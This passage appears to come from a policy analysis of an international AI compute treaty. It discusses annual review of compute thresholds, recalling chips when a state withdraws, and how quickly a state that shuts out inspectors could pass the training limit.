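The experts would also review the numbers every year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a compute threshold when a new model matches earlier performance with fewer operations, and the size that defines a large cluster should fall with it. If the threshold fell to a third of its old value and the cluster size stayed the same, a permitted cluster could reach the new threshold in a third of the time.

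Suppose a state with 100,000 chips, 30,000 of them made domestically, gives notice of withdrawal. If the recall covered only imported chips, the state could still pass the training limit in 23 hours, which is why the design also covers domestic ones. If the state cooperates, it has only small clusters left by day 180, and even the largest would take years to reach the limit.

If the state shuts the inspectors out instead, it can pass the limit about seven hours after it starts the run, well before the 24 hours are over. A shorter trigger would catch the run sooner but would also turn more power failures and storms into international incidents. Short chip licences could stop the run without inspectors, once engineers can make them secure against a government openly trying to break them. Until then, the design can deprive such a state of new chips, foreign models and trade, but cannot prevent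 the first run.
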